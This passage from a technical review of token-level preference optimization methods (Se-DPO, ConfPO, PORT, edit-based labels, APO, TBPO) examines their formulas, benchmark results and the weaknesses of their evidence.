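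Neither the true reward nor the noise in the formula can be observed, so Se-DPO uses the size of the implicit token reward, $|\hat r_t|$, in place of the true reward, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution as a guide to the noise. To check the use of entropy, the researchers estimated the noise as the variance of each token's implicit reward over the second half of training, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two. But this variance also includes any real change in a token's reward, so the researchers count changes between checkpoints as noise here while citing them elsewhere as evidence that token importance changes during training.

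The formula also gives very large credits where entropy is close to zero. Se-DPO therefore replaces it with a network with 16 hidden units that takes the two quantities as inputs and outputs a positive number. The network has only 65 parameters, so it takes little compute to train, and total training time on a 3-billion-parameter model rose by about 7%. Every credit is one during the warmup, which is the first 4% of training steps.

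This network has less scope to exploit the loss than SparsePO's. Its inputs include the size of a token's reward, but not the reward's sign or which response the token comes from. In the two-token example, a network that gave more credit to larger rewards would favour the token with a log-ratio of −5 and increase the loss. This network can learn only general patterns, such as how much credit to give a large reward when entropy is low.

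The learned credits look reasonable in the paper's examples. Variable names in code tend to receive more credit than comment markers, and character names receive more in stories. Line breaks sometimes receive high credit in poems, where they are part of the structure. *Se-DPO* also reports almost no correlation between high credit and the variance of the implicit reward over the final checkpoints, so the network was not simply amplifying unstable tokens.

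### Whether token importance drifts

The evidence for updating the credits comes from two measurements from different training runs. Each compares the top 20% of tokens early in training with the top 20% at the end. The second run used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model.

| Measure of importance | Training run | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the implicit token reward | Plain DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 56% |
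| Learned credit | Se-DPO with LoRA | 33.6% |

Two random selections would overlap by 20%, so both rankings persisted to some extent. The credit network was also changing, so the lower figure doesn't show that importance drifts faster than the raw rewards suggest. Drift also doesn't show that the later ranking is more accurate. *Se-DPO* argues that the ranking settles as the noise of early training fades, but the learning rate decayed towards zero in the main experiments, which would also make a ranking settle.

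A more direct test compares updated credits with credits frozen at the end of the warmup. The table gives win rates without length control for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and includes versions with different warmups.

| Credits | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All equal (DPO) | 29.6 | 23.2 |
| Frozen after 4% of training | 30.1 | 23.8 |
| Updated after 4% | 34.2 | 28.8 |
| Updated from the start | 32.6 | 22.1 |
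| Updated after 20% | 31.2 | 22.8 |
| Updated after 50% | 32.1 | 25.2 |

Frozen credits barely improved on DPO, while updated credits gained about five points on both benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap between frozen and updated credits was 5 to 11 points. However, the credits were frozen very early in training, when the implicit rewards were still small. The credit network also doesn't train during the warmup, so any credits it produced then would come from untrained parameters. Freezing the credits at the end of one run and using them in a second would better test whether they need to change.

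The warmup results also make the advantage of updating less clear. The versions that started updating credits after 20% or 50% of training had Arena-Hard scores close to the frozen version's. The best warmup also depended on the measure. With no warmup, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 33.0, slightly higher than the default's 32.6.

Frozen weights can work well if they come from a good source. GAW-PO computes its weights only once, from gradients at the start of training. Dutulescu and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with three seeds, and it averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO. They also lowered beta to 0.002, which lets the model move much further from the reference and so should make outdated weights most harmful. DPO lost almost all of its performance in that setting, while GAW-PO rose to 47.82. The drawback is that calculating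 the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

### Selecting uncertain tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, avoid a trained network altogether. They keep only the tokens whose current probability is no higher than the average token probability in the response. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the selected tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

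$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|S_w|}\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid s^w_t)-\frac{\beta}{|S_l|}\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid s^l_t)-\gamma\right)$$

This is the SimPO loss with a mask, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. Yoon and colleagues chose uncertain tokens because these tend to have larger gradients and, according to research on human reading, carry more information than predictable ones. The mask selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

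The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for two models fine-tuned from base versions.

| Tokens in the loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random selection, same share | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Probability below 0.6 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Probability below the response's average | 28.9 | 28.3 |

The random control used the same number of tokens, so it shows that the choice of tokens mattered. The advantage over SimPO is much less certain. It is only 1.3 to 1.8 points, close to the reported standard deviation of about 1.5, and Yoon and colleagues tuned the settings for ConfPO but took SimPO's from its original paper. For Llama 3, the ordinary win rate rose by 7 points, but the answers also became about 50% longer.

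Adding the mask to DPO raised the scores from 18.1 to 23.3 and from 25.4 to 29.4. That version doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so it also cuts the average coefficient by about half. Some of the gain may therefore come from a lower effective beta.

Yoon and colleagues also trained one model on all tokens, one on only the uncertain tokens and one on only the confident tokens. All three learned to rank the training pairs accurately, measured on the tokens they trained on. But training on only the confident tokens did not improve the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and sometimes lowered it. Low loss or high ranking accuracy on the tokens a mask selects is therefore weak evidence that the answers have improved.

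ConfPO's mask has no trainable parameters, but it changes during training because it depends on the model's token probabilities. If a chosen response has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the mask selects the two tokens below it. Their average log-probability is −1.50. If training raises the 0.5 to 0.7, the average becomes 0.65 and that token drops out of the mask. Only the 0.1 token remains, so the response's score falls to −2.30 even though the model now gives the response a higher probability. By contrast, a selected token in a rejected response usually stays in the mask as training makes it less likely, so the mask doesn't stop training from lowering its probability further.

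In the earlier arithmetic pair, a model that can add already gives the "5" in "25" a high probability, so the mask would probably drop it and keep the wrong "4". This is reasonable, since the model can already produce the right answer. But if the model gives the wrong "4" a high probability, the mask drops the "4" and training does not directly correct the mistake.

### Reweighting for wrong labels

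Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use the model's probabilities to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. They pair the tokens of the two responses by position and give each pair the weight

$$\omega_t=\gamma\exp\!\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big)$$

Here $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the percentile ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens' probabilities among all tokens in the batch. If the model assigns the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one, PORT reduces the weight because the label may be wrong. Both responses have the same weight at each position, so the terms from a shared opening still cancel.

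Zhu and colleagues derive a related formula by minimizing an upper bound on the error that wrong labels add to the gradient. It gives less weight to positions where gradients are large and labels are likely wrong. The percentile difference is a rough substitute for this, with a correlation of 0.45, or about a fifth of the variation explained. The theory also assumes that the weights average one and don't change if the two responses are swapped, but PORT's weights meet neither condition.

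With $\gamma$ at 1.5 and $\rho$ at 0.3, the weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so even the most suspicious token has more weight than in DPO. In the arithmetic pair, a model that can add would give the final digits a weight near 2 when the label is right and near 1.1 when it is wrong.

With 30% of the labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, a simulated feedback dataset, Llama 2 7B trained with PORT beat its starting model in 67.6% of comparisons. The win rate was 56.8% with DPO and 64.8% with SamS, which selects whole pairs. With Qwen3-4B, SamS did slightly better than PORT.

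The safety experiment used the harmlessness pairs in Anthropic HH for training. As the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the proportion of safe answers fell from 45% to 38% with DPO but only from 56% to 53% with PORT. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is about five points. The classifier's standard for safety is also lenient. In the paper's example, a user asks how to push their sister into a river, and the "harmless" answer is a rambling account of somebody's Mother's Day.

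PORT relies on the model's existing preferences, which helps when a label is wrong but hurts when those preferences are wrong. In a small experiment, Zhu and colleagues divided 128 pairs by how clearly the starting model separated the two responses. Under DPO, the loss fell at about the same rate in both groups, but under PORT, it fell much more slowly for the unclear pairs. The labels on these pairs were less reliable, since a separate reward model agreed with only 59% of them, compared with 83% for the clear pairs. But the unclear pairs probably also include the correct labels that the model had the most to learn from.

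### Penalizing risky tokens

The feedback runs in the opposite direction in the method of Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*. They leave the DPO loss as it is and add a penalty on tokens in the rejected response that training has made more likely. Each token's risk is $r_t=g(\ell_t)$, where $g$ is a function with no negative values. The method selects the set $\Omega$ of tokens whose risk is at least

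$$\tau=m+\kappa\cdot\mathrm{median}_t\,|r_t-m|$$

where $m$ is the median risk in the response and $\kappa$ sets how strict the selection is. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega}r_t$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ rises during training, and $\lambda$ also rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in the experiments. A token's risk falls as its probability falls back towards the reference, so the penalty corrects itself.

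The threshold fails when $g$ is ReLU, one of the suggested choices, because every token that has become less likely then has a risk of zero. Once more than half of the tokens in a rejected response have become less likely, as often happens in DPO, the median and the threshold are both zero, and the method selects every token. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, avoids this problem.

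Ji and Wan report an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 73.4%, compared with 62.8% for DPO, and an increase in safe answers from 76.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 58.3% to 67.5%. With 20% of labels flipped, performance fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO. They attribute this robustness to penalizing only risky tokens, but the full DPO loss still trains on every token of a flipped pair, and the penalty then applies to the better response. They also report a large fall in average risk, which is weak evidence of better answers because the loss penalizes risk directly.

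GAW-PO is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that a token in a rejected response may become more likely because it is also useful in chosen responses. For example, the token may be part of a correct step in a calculation that later goes wrong. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on such tokens, while TLRS-DPO increases it.

### Normalization, bounds, floors and warmup

Normalization stops a network from shrinking or inflating all the weights together, as SparsePO's network could, but it doesn't prevent the shortcut in the two-token example, where the weights already average one. PORT's settings show how much the overall scale can matter. With $\rho$ at 0.3, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the average margin between chosen and rejected responses on held-out data from 0.09 to 0.31. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, the margin stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 as $\rho$ varied from 0.1 to 0.5. Giving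 every token a weight of 1.5 would be a useful control for PORT's other results.

An upper bound keeps a single weight from growing too large. *Se-DPO* relies on normalizing the weights to a mean of one, but a single token in a 400-token response could still, in principle, have a weight of 400. PORT's limits are much tighter, since its largest possible weight is 1.8 times its smallest.

A minimum weight helps with the opposite problem, where a useful token loses its weight early and can't recover. SparsePO's learned mask has no minimum in practice. Se-DPO's credits are always positive but can be tiny. In TLRS-DPO, every token keeps its ordinary DPO weight. ConfPO has no minimum, but it recalculates the mask at every step, so a token can return when the probabilities change.

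PORT stops the gradient at its weights, treating them as constants, so training can't lower the loss by changing the model's probabilities just to get more favourable weights. Se-DPO's credits depend on the model's own log-ratios, but its printed algorithm has no stop-gradient for them.

Warmup protects against weights based on too little information, which matters most for Se-DPO because every implicit reward is zero at the start. TLRS-DPO's gradual schedule serves a similar purpose, and removing it lowered accuracy on a subset of the mathematics problems from 80.7% to 76.3%. PORT has no warmup, but its theory suggests that it may need one. According to that analysis, when labels are flipped at random, PORT helps only once the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong order. That probability is 50% at the start of training, so with 30% of labels flipped,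 the model must first learn to give the correct order of clean pairs an average probability above 70%.

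## Token labels from minimal edits and corrections

The weighting rules so far infer which tokens matter from a model's behaviour or a token's position or frequency. An edit gives more direct evidence, because if someone fixes a response by changing three words, those words are probably what was wrong with it. The original becomes the rejected response and the correction the chosen one, and comparing the two gives every token a label.

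### From an edit to token labels

Suppose a model writes "The Danube flows into the Caspian Sea." and an editor changes "Caspian" to "Black". A program can recover the edit by finding the longest run of tokens that occurs in both responses, here "The Danube flows into the", and repeating the search in the text on either side. The next match is "Sea.", which leaves "Caspian" as a deleted token and "Black" as an inserted one. The rest are kept. A training method can then give the changed tokens more weight, or the kept tokens less, in the weighted loss described earlier.

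The labels also help explain what ordinary DPO does with such a pair. The table gives made-up log-ratios from partway through training, with each word counted as one token.

| Tokens | Label | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows into the | Kept, before the edit | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Black / Caspian | Inserted / deleted | 0.40 | −1.60 | 2.00 |
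| Sea | Kept, after the edit | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Full stop | Kept, after the edit | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| End marker | Kept, after the edit | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | | −0.25 | −2.27 | 2.02 |

The two responses are identical before the edit, so their log-ratios there cancel exactly. After the edit, even unchanged tokens have different prefixes. For example, "Sea" follows "Black" in one response and "Caspian" in the other, so its two log-ratios can differ and it stays in the loss. An edit near the start of a 300-token answer therefore leaves nearly 300 unchanged tokens in the loss.

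In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of the cancellation. If the model is unsure of a correct token in the shared opening, DPO does nothing directly to make that token more likely. The cancellation also requires the loss to treat both responses alike. TDPO2, from Zeng and colleagues, doesn't do this because it passes a gradient only through the rejected response's sequential KL.

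### Human corrections in RLHF-V

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) collected corrections to answers from Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. Annotators rewrote only the parts that did not match the image. The 1,400 corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 changed segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Their dense DPO replaces the log-probability of each response with a weighted average. If $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $C$ the set of changed ones, the score is

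$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

With $\gamma$ at 5, as in the experiments, four changed tokens in a 64-token response receive 25% of the weight instead of 6%. Dividing by $N$ also makes every coefficient much smaller. With the experiments' $\beta$ of 0.5, each unchanged token in this example has a coefficient of about 0.006 and each changed one about 0.03. If the correction has more changed tokens than the original, $N$ differs between the two responses and the shared opening no longer cancels exactly.

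Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a set of human-written answers to questions about images. The table shows the percentage of responses with each type of hallucination, as judged by human annotators on 146 test cases.

| Training | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
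| VQAv2, then DPO on corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| VQAv2, then dense DPO on corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only hallucinated objects. Across all hallucination types, the relative reduction was 26%, and half of it came from VQAv2. Training on the corrections with plain DPO removed another 7.6 percentage points. The extra weight on changed tokens removed only 2.0 points more, or about three responses, and hallucinated numbers became more common. The corrections seem to have mattered much more than the weights. CHiP, the image-description method from the section on sequential KL, gained more from its segment weights.

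Training on 200 of the corrections gave about the same hallucination rate as training on 2,200 human rankings from another project. The rankings covered different responses, however, so the type of feedback may not fully explain why fewer corrections were needed.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the Danube example, the gap between the responses has grown to 2.02 nats, but the chosen response has become slightly less likely than it was under the reference model. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the gap. The gradient explains why pairs with small edits are especially prone to this problem.

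The two responses share a prefix at the edited position, so DPO's pushes on the logits of all tokens other than "Black" and "Caspian" cancel there. Before scaling by beta and the pair's weight, DPO pushes the logit of "Black" up by one and that of "Caspian" down by one. This makes "Black" more likely, as intended.

The tokens after the edit are the problem. Suppose "Sea" has probability $p_w$ after "Black" and $p_l$ after "Caspian". DPO pushes its logit up by $1-p_w$ in the chosen response and down by $1-p_l$ in the rejected one. If the two prefixes look so similar to the model that each push carries over fully to the other, the net push is

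$$(1-p_w)-(1-p_l)=p_l-p_w$$

If "Sea" has probability 0.95 after the correct word and 0.85 after the wrong one, the net push is −0.10. Training then makes "Sea" less likely in both responses because it was more predictable after the correct word. When many such pushes add up over a long ending, the ending can lose more probability than the edited word gains.

Real models distinguish the prefixes to some extent, which weakens the effect. A fall in the chosen response's probability is not harmful in itself, but the lost probability can go to responses worse than either in the pair.

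Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues analyzed the problem in *Smaug* (2024) and proposed DPO-Positive as a remedy. It adds a penalty inside the sigmoid when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty depends on the likelihood of the whole response, so a single token can become less likely without triggering it. If "Black" lost 2 nats of log-probability and the other tokens gained 2 in total, the penalty would be zero.

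### Contrastive revisions and Anchored Preference Optimization

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the preference pairs from that of the loss. Their method for making pairs, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), has the model being trained write an answer and a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo revise the answers. For comparison, they built three other sets of pairs from the same prompts.

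They also proposed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that control whether each response becomes more or less likely. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are beta times the two response log-ratios, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}&=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}&=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)
\end{aligned}$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data whose chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. It suits a model that is already better than its data.

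Unlike DPO, APO-zero can also train an opening that both responses share. It pushes on each response in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which shrinks as the response's reward $\hat r$ moves away from zero. When $\hat r_w$ is 0.5 and $\hat r_l$ is −2, the upward push from the preferred response is 0.235 and the downward push from the rejected one is 0.105, so the shared opening becomes more likely.

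The table shows the change in score on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a checkpoint after each of 18 epochs. Overlap is the number of tokens the two responses share, as a percentage of all tokens that appear in either.

| Preference pairs | Overlap | DPO, best | DPO, mean | APO-zero, best | APO-zero, mean |
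|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Ranked answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 |
| Llama's answer and a new one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

With APO-zero, revisions gave the best result, but with DPO they did worse than ranked pairs from the same model. Pairs with a new GPT-4 Turbo answer did badly under both losses, so the quality of the chosen response alone doesn't explain the success of revisions. APO-down, which is designed to make the revisions less likely, lowered the score by an average of 5.22 points. With DPO, the probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs first changed as it did with APO-zero, then as it did with APO-down. This happened with all four kinds of pairs,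 so small edits aren't the only cause.

The advantage of revisions is less clear on other tests. On the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, the best APO-zero checkpoint gained 5.95 points when trained on revisions and 5.35 when trained on ranked pairs from Llama. On AlpacaEval 2, ranked pairs gave the larger gain, 7.63 points compared with 5.08 for revisions. Reporting the best checkpoints also overstates the improvement, because the researchers selected them using the same benchmark they report.

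These revisions were not very minimal either. They overlapped with the original answers only slightly more than two separate Llama answers overlapped with each other. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from 2 to 3, but also reworded the introduction and added a passage about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Token labels from this pair would mark many words unrelated to the error.

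### Protecting uncertain tokens in structured output

Fodeh and colleagues studied a task where edits are small. Their models read a text and return a list of records in JSON, a format made of field names, values and punctuation. PV-Miner covers messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC covers scientific abstracts. Only 20% of the output tokens in PV-Miner and 13% in SciERC determine whether a record is correct.

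The chosen response in each pair is the correct output. Experts designed 40% of the rejected responses around distinctions that annotators find hard. The other 60% imitate mistakes that the fine-tuned model made on validation data. Each changes a label, removes or adds a record, or links a record to the wrong one.

TAB-PO (token-adaptive barrier preference optimization) adds a penalty on uncertain tokens in the chosen response to the DPO loss:

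$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

Here $G$ contains the chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.87 in the main experiments. If $G$ is empty, the penalty is zero. The penalty needs no alignment between the responses, and it can raise the probability of uncertain tokens in the shared opening.

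The researchers compared TAB-PO with DPO-Positive and other losses on six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in F1 relative to the fine-tuned starting models. F1 falls when a model misses records or produces false ones.

| Method | PV-Miner, main labels | PV-Miner, detailed labels | SciERC, relations | SciERC, coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
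| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| TDPO | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

DPO-Positive improved on DPO by less than one point in every column, while TAB-PO improved on DPO-Positive by about five to eight points. This fits the idea that a penalty on the whole response misses drops in probability at single tokens. But TAB-PO's penalty is also extra supervised training on correct outputs, and the ablation study has no model trained with the penalty alone, so it is unclear how much the preference pairs contributed.

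On Llama 3.2 3B, lowering the threshold $\tau$ to 0.25 reduced the F1 for PV-Miner's main labels from 80.5 to 61.6, far below DPO's 74.8. This drop is surprising because a lower threshold selects fewer tokens, which should bring the result closer to DPO's. The likely reason is that dividing by $|G|$ concentrates the full penalty on a few very unlikely tokens. Raising $\tau$ to 0.95 made almost no difference.

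### Sycophancy and the rejected response

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used edits to train models for practice conversations with autistic children. The models tended to be sycophantic. If a child said that excavators have wings, a model might agree, whereas a therapist would withhold praise and repeat the question. GPT-4.1 made small edits to turn sycophantic replies into acceptable ones and vice versa. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

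TD-DPO (token-level difference DPO) aligns the chosen and rejected responses in each pair and reweights only the rejected one. Its changed tokens get a weight of 2 and its kept tokens 0.5, while all tokens in the chosen response get a weight of 1. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy rose from 58.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 86.8% with DPO and 92.3% with TD-DPO. Further supervised training on the chosen replies alone reached only 68.1%. A human expert's ratings showed a similar difference between DPO and TD-DPO. On two other models, TD-DPO's advantage over DPO was larger, at 9 to 10 points.

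DPO also damaged the model's style. The average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, often because the model repeated a question. After a complete reference reply, the DPO model gave the end marker a much lower probability than the fine-tuned model did. TD-DPO largely avoided both problems.

Lai and colleagues attribute this to less drift on kept tokens, which they measured directly. The weights may provide a more specific explanation. When the two responses share an opening, TD-DPO adds each log-ratio in it with a weight of 1 for the chosen response and subtracts it with a weight of 0.5 for the rejected one. The remaining half makes the shared opening more likely, much as supervised training would. Reweighting only the chosen response makes the opening less likely.

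| Response with token weights | Net weight on a shared opening | Replies without sycophancy | Average tokens | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (DPO) | 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| Chosen only | −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.28% |
| Both | 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Both, with kept tokens masked | 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| Rejected only (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.33% |

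Results for sycophancy and repetition are best when the net weight is positive and worst when it is negative. If the end marker counts as a kept token, the same imbalance would also make the model more likely to stop, which could explain why TD-DPO's replies are even shorter than the fine-tuned model's.

Lai and colleagues take the masked version's lower score as evidence that kept tokens provide a necessary anchor. But unlike TD-DPO, masking sets the weight of kept tokens to zero and applies to both responses. The masked version scored only 2.2 points, or four replies, below the version that weights both responses, and its replies were less repetitive.

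Keeping edits small helped modestly. When GPT-4.1 could rewrite freely, the share of replies without sycophancy fell by 2.7 points with DPO and 4.4 points with TD-DPO.

Researchers can also use edit labels to test weighting rules that don't use edits. ConfPO, described in the previous section, selects tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Lai and colleagues compared its selection with the changed tokens in their rejected replies and found an F1 of 0.63, barely above the 0.59 for a random selection of the same size. The model assigned high probability to many of the words that made a reply sycophantic.

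### Token scores without an edited response

Edited pairs require someone to write the edits. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, instead ask how a model would edit each response, without generating the edit. They show the reference model a response with an instruction to rewrite it, once to make it better and once to make it worse. They then compute the probability of each original token under both instructions:

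$$\hat r_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\right)-0.5$$

A token with probability 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second scores 0.25. A wrong word should score below zero, because a better rewrite would probably replace it. T-REG adds a term to the DPO loss that, in both responses, makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The term shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

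| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO with supervised loss on the whole chosen response | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| T-REG without fading | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| T-REG with scores from a DPO model | 49.8 | 36.9 |

Raising the probability of every token in the chosen response made the model worse, so T-REG's improvement doesn't come simply from making chosen responses more likely. But removing the fading eliminated most of the improvement, and scores from a DPO model gave much of the benefit on AlpacaEval 2. The only direct check of T-REG's learned token rewards is a set of three examples, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative test.

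TKPO (token-level preference self-alignment optimization) goes further and needs only one response per prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Preference Self-Alignment Optimization for Multi-style Outline Controllable Generation*, trained models to write outlines of articles in a requested style, such as literary or objective. At each position in a good literary outline, the method asks the model for an objective one and samples several next tokens. These become the rejected tokens, and the outline's own token is the chosen one:

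$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TKPO}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\pi_\theta(y_w)/\tau)}{\exp(\pi_\theta(y_w)/\tau)+\sum_{y_l}\exp(\pi_\theta(y_l)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, and the full loss also includes ordinary supervised training. All the tokens in a comparison follow the same prefix, which avoids the problem of identical words after different prefixes. A sampled token that matches the chosen one contributes no gradient of its own, so the comparison has little effect on words common to both styles.

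TKPO is only loosely linked to the Bradley–Terry model, because its derivation drops a logarithm and compares probabilities instead of log-ratios. On the style task with Qwen2.5-3B, TKPO scored 43.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference outline, and DPO scored 37.5. Supervised training without the TKPO term scored 40.6, so the token comparisons added about three points. Each TKPO training step took 56% as long as a DPO step. The method needs a clear opposite to request, which is easier to find for style than for factual accuracy.

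### What edits cannot label

The words an edit changes are not always where the response went wrong. If a correction only adds a missing warning, for example, the rejected response has no changed tokens, so TD-DPO would give all of it the low weight for kept text. In a JSON list that stops one record too early, the first difference is a closing bracket where the correct output has a comma. Fodeh and colleagues classify both as formatting, but here the choice between them determines whether the list ends. A model can still learn not to omit things, since the chosen response contains the missing text. On PV-Miner, pairs with deleted records worked about as well as pairs with changed labels.

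If an editor moves an answer's conclusion to the beginning, the alignment marks it as inserted in one place and deleted in another, even though none of its words were wrong. Tone problems often involve many words that are harmless individually, and fixing them can change most of a response.

In *TD-DPO*, the similarity between chosen and rejected replies depended on what the child had said. It averaged 47% when the child made a factual error, but only 26% when the child changed the subject and the model wrongly followed, because the correction had to return to the original topic. TD-DPO still reduced both kinds of mistake compared with DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failures after factual errors fell from 14 to 9 of the 182 replies, and failures after changes of subject fell from 10 to 5. Less precise labels evidently didn't prevent learning in these short replies, but in a long answer they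 would mark much more irrelevant text.

Errors with an earlier cause are harder to label. Suppose a model has to count the pens in three boxes of eight and writes "3 + 8 = 11, so there are 11 pens". If an editor changes only the last number to 24, the chosen response contradicts the calculation before it. The final number gets the label, and training teaches the model to write 24 after an incorrect calculation. The actual mistake is the plus sign, but both responses share it, so its log-ratio cancels.

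A careful editor would correct the plus sign and both totals. The alignment would then mark all three changes, and RLHF-V's dense DPO would weight them equally, even though the incorrect plus sign caused the incorrect totals. Giving extra weight only to the first change would target the cause in this example, but it would miss later errors that are independent of the first.

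## Preference models defined at each token

Weights and edit labels change how much each token contributes to a predicted preference, but TDPO and TIS-DPO still predict only which whole response in each pair a person would choose. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that such methods only redistribute a response-level signal over the tokens, so they don't explicitly require the model to choose a good token at each prefix.

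Zeng and colleagues derive TDPO by starting from the Bradley–Terry model for whole responses and rewriting it in terms of advantages. The appendix to *TIS-DPO* calls its preference model token-level, but like TDPO's, it sums the advantages in each response and passes the difference between the two sums through a single sigmoid.

### One comparison per position

The alternative, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), makes a prediction at every position. If $s^w_t$ and $s^l_t$ are the two responses' prefixes at position $t$, the chosen response's token wins with probability

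$$p_t=\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y_{w,t})-S(s^l_t,y_{l,t})\big)$$

The score $S$ is the reference model's Q-value in TBPO-Q and its advantage in TBPO-A. Both versions aim for the optimal policy of TDPO's one-step objective, so TDPO's formulas carry over. The number inside the sigmoid is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TBPO-Q:}\quad &\beta(\ell_{w,t}-\ell_{l,t})+\beta\big(\log Z(s^w_t)-\log Z(s^l_t)\big)\\
\text{TBPO-A:}\quad &\beta(\ell_{w,t}-\ell_{l,t})+\beta\,(K_{w,t}-K_{l,t})
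\end{aligned}$$

where $\ell$ is the token log-ratio, $Z$ the partition function at a prefix and $K$ the forward KL there. The last term in each line corrects for the different prefixes and would be zero if the prefixes were the same. Nguyen and colleagues write it as a weight $w_t$, but it acts as an offset inside the sigmoid and doesn't multiply the log-ratios. In TBPO-Q, if the chosen response is already on a better path, the offset raises the predicted probability and training pushes less on the next token.

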